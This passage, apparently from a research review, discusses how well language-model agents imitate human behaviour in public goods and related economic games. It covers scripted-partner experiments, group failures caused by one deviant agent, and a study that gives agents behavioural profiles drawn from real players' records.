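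People may also expect machines to reason differently. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), an earlier review by Teo, describes an experiment in which people chose lower numbers in the beauty contest game when their opponents were language models. A person's behaviour in a mixed group therefore depends partly on their beliefs about machines, so researchers cannot assume that the person would behave the same way in an all-human group.

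The most detailed test of language models with scripted partners is the 2026 experiment by Huynh and colleagues. In it, six players had to pay a total of 120 units into a pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. One model played with five partners that either all paid 0 or all paid 4 in every round. Partners who always pay 4 reach the target on their own after six rounds, while a model whose partners always pay 0 cannot reach it. It may be sensible for a model without this information to pay at first, but anything it pays once the outcome is settled is wasted. The table shows the average number of units paid per game.

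| Model | Before, partners pay 0 | Before, partners pay 4 | After, partners pay 0 | After, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Three models stopped paying almost as soon as payment became pointless, so they kept track of what their partners did. Qwen and Grok went on paying, perhaps partly because the prompt listed every payment but not the total, which they had to add up themselves. In all the models except Grok, the type of partner explained most of the variation in payments, while the level of risk explained at most 5 percent. These models therefore differ from the unconditional group, even though their payments barely changed with the risk.

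Qwen3-235B also shows that agents can produce a pattern seen in people by following a different rule. When it played with copies of itself, nearly all the agents stopped contributing in the last round, which looks like the drop in cooperation that people show at the end of a game. But the agents skipped the last contribution just as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so they seem to have responded to the round number rather than the state of the pool.

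One such agent can change the result for everybody. Six copies of Gemini reached the target in every game, but five copies with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30. The Gemini agents paid exactly their share, which left nothing to cover a missing payment. Groups of Claude agents, which paid slightly more than necessary, did better. So a group of identical copies can look reliably cooperative but fail when one member is different, and a human group almost certainly has such a member.

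*Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar failure in a twelve-month game where five agents share a limited resource. Four agents that could sustain the resource among themselves never lasted the full twelve months when the fifth had antisocial training. In the first month of one run, that agent caught 30 tons of fish while each of the others caught 10. With a catch that large, the stock may run out whatever the others do, so we cannot tell from the failure alone whether they copied the greedy agent, tried to restrain it or carried on as before.

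### Profiles built from people's earlier behaviour

If agents are too alike and respond to others in the wrong way, researchers can try giving each one a description of a real person. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026), Na, Zhu and colleagues tested which descriptions help. They used records of 3,691 people who had played public goods games under 366 sets of rules. One language model read each person's record and scored them from 0 to 10 on up to 30 features, citing evidence for each score. Another model then played the game with the resulting profile in its prompt.

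The researchers compared simulations with different features on some of the earlier games and kept the features that improved the match. They then simulated 250 further games, which new people had played under 40 new sets of rules, and compared the results with what those people had done. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than assuming every contribution is equally likely, and a score of 100 means it matched the players as closely as another sample of people would.

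| Description in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| General-purpose personas, three kinds | −8.7 to 18.6 |
| One feature: withdrawal after others behave badly | 65.5 |
| Two features: withdrawal and understanding of the rules | 59.0 |
| All features that the person's record supported | 62.5 |

The most useful single feature in a profile was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others free-ride or cause conflict. This part of conditional cooperation drives the decline in people's contributions, and most agents in earlier experiments lacked it. Adding more features gave no clear improvement, and some features, such as how readily a person gave rewards, made the simulations less accurate when used alone.

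The gain is large, and it held up under new rules, which few other attempts to imitate people in these games have tested. But besides a score, the profile quoted evidence, such as the amounts a person had contributed before and after others gave nothing. The agents may have copied those amounts instead of following the general tendency, and Na and colleagues note that their design measures the effect of the whole description. When they used different language models to write the profiles or play the games, the best features changed, so a useful feature may not be a stable trait of the person.

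The rules were also only partly new. Na and colleagues drew profiles for games with punishment from earlier games with punishment, and they did the same for rewards and communication. The results therefore do not show that the method could predict how people would react when first able to punish.

The score measures how close the simulated groups' earnings were to those of human groups, but groups can earn the same amount in different ways. Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributes 10 and nobody punishes, each player earns 26. Each player also earns 26 if everyone contributes 20, spends 1.5 on punishing others and loses 4.5 to punishment. A simulation could therefore match human earnings even if its agents contributed and punished in different amounts than people do.

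Na and colleagues found an error of this kind in another game, in which two players each request an amount of money and can earn a bonus that depends on the other's request. Adding profiles to the simulation brought the overall distribution of requests much closer to the human one, raising the score from 12.2 to 73.5. But many of these requests were made in the wrong situations, so the simulation without profiles was more accurate when the researchers compared each request with what people had done under the same payoffs.
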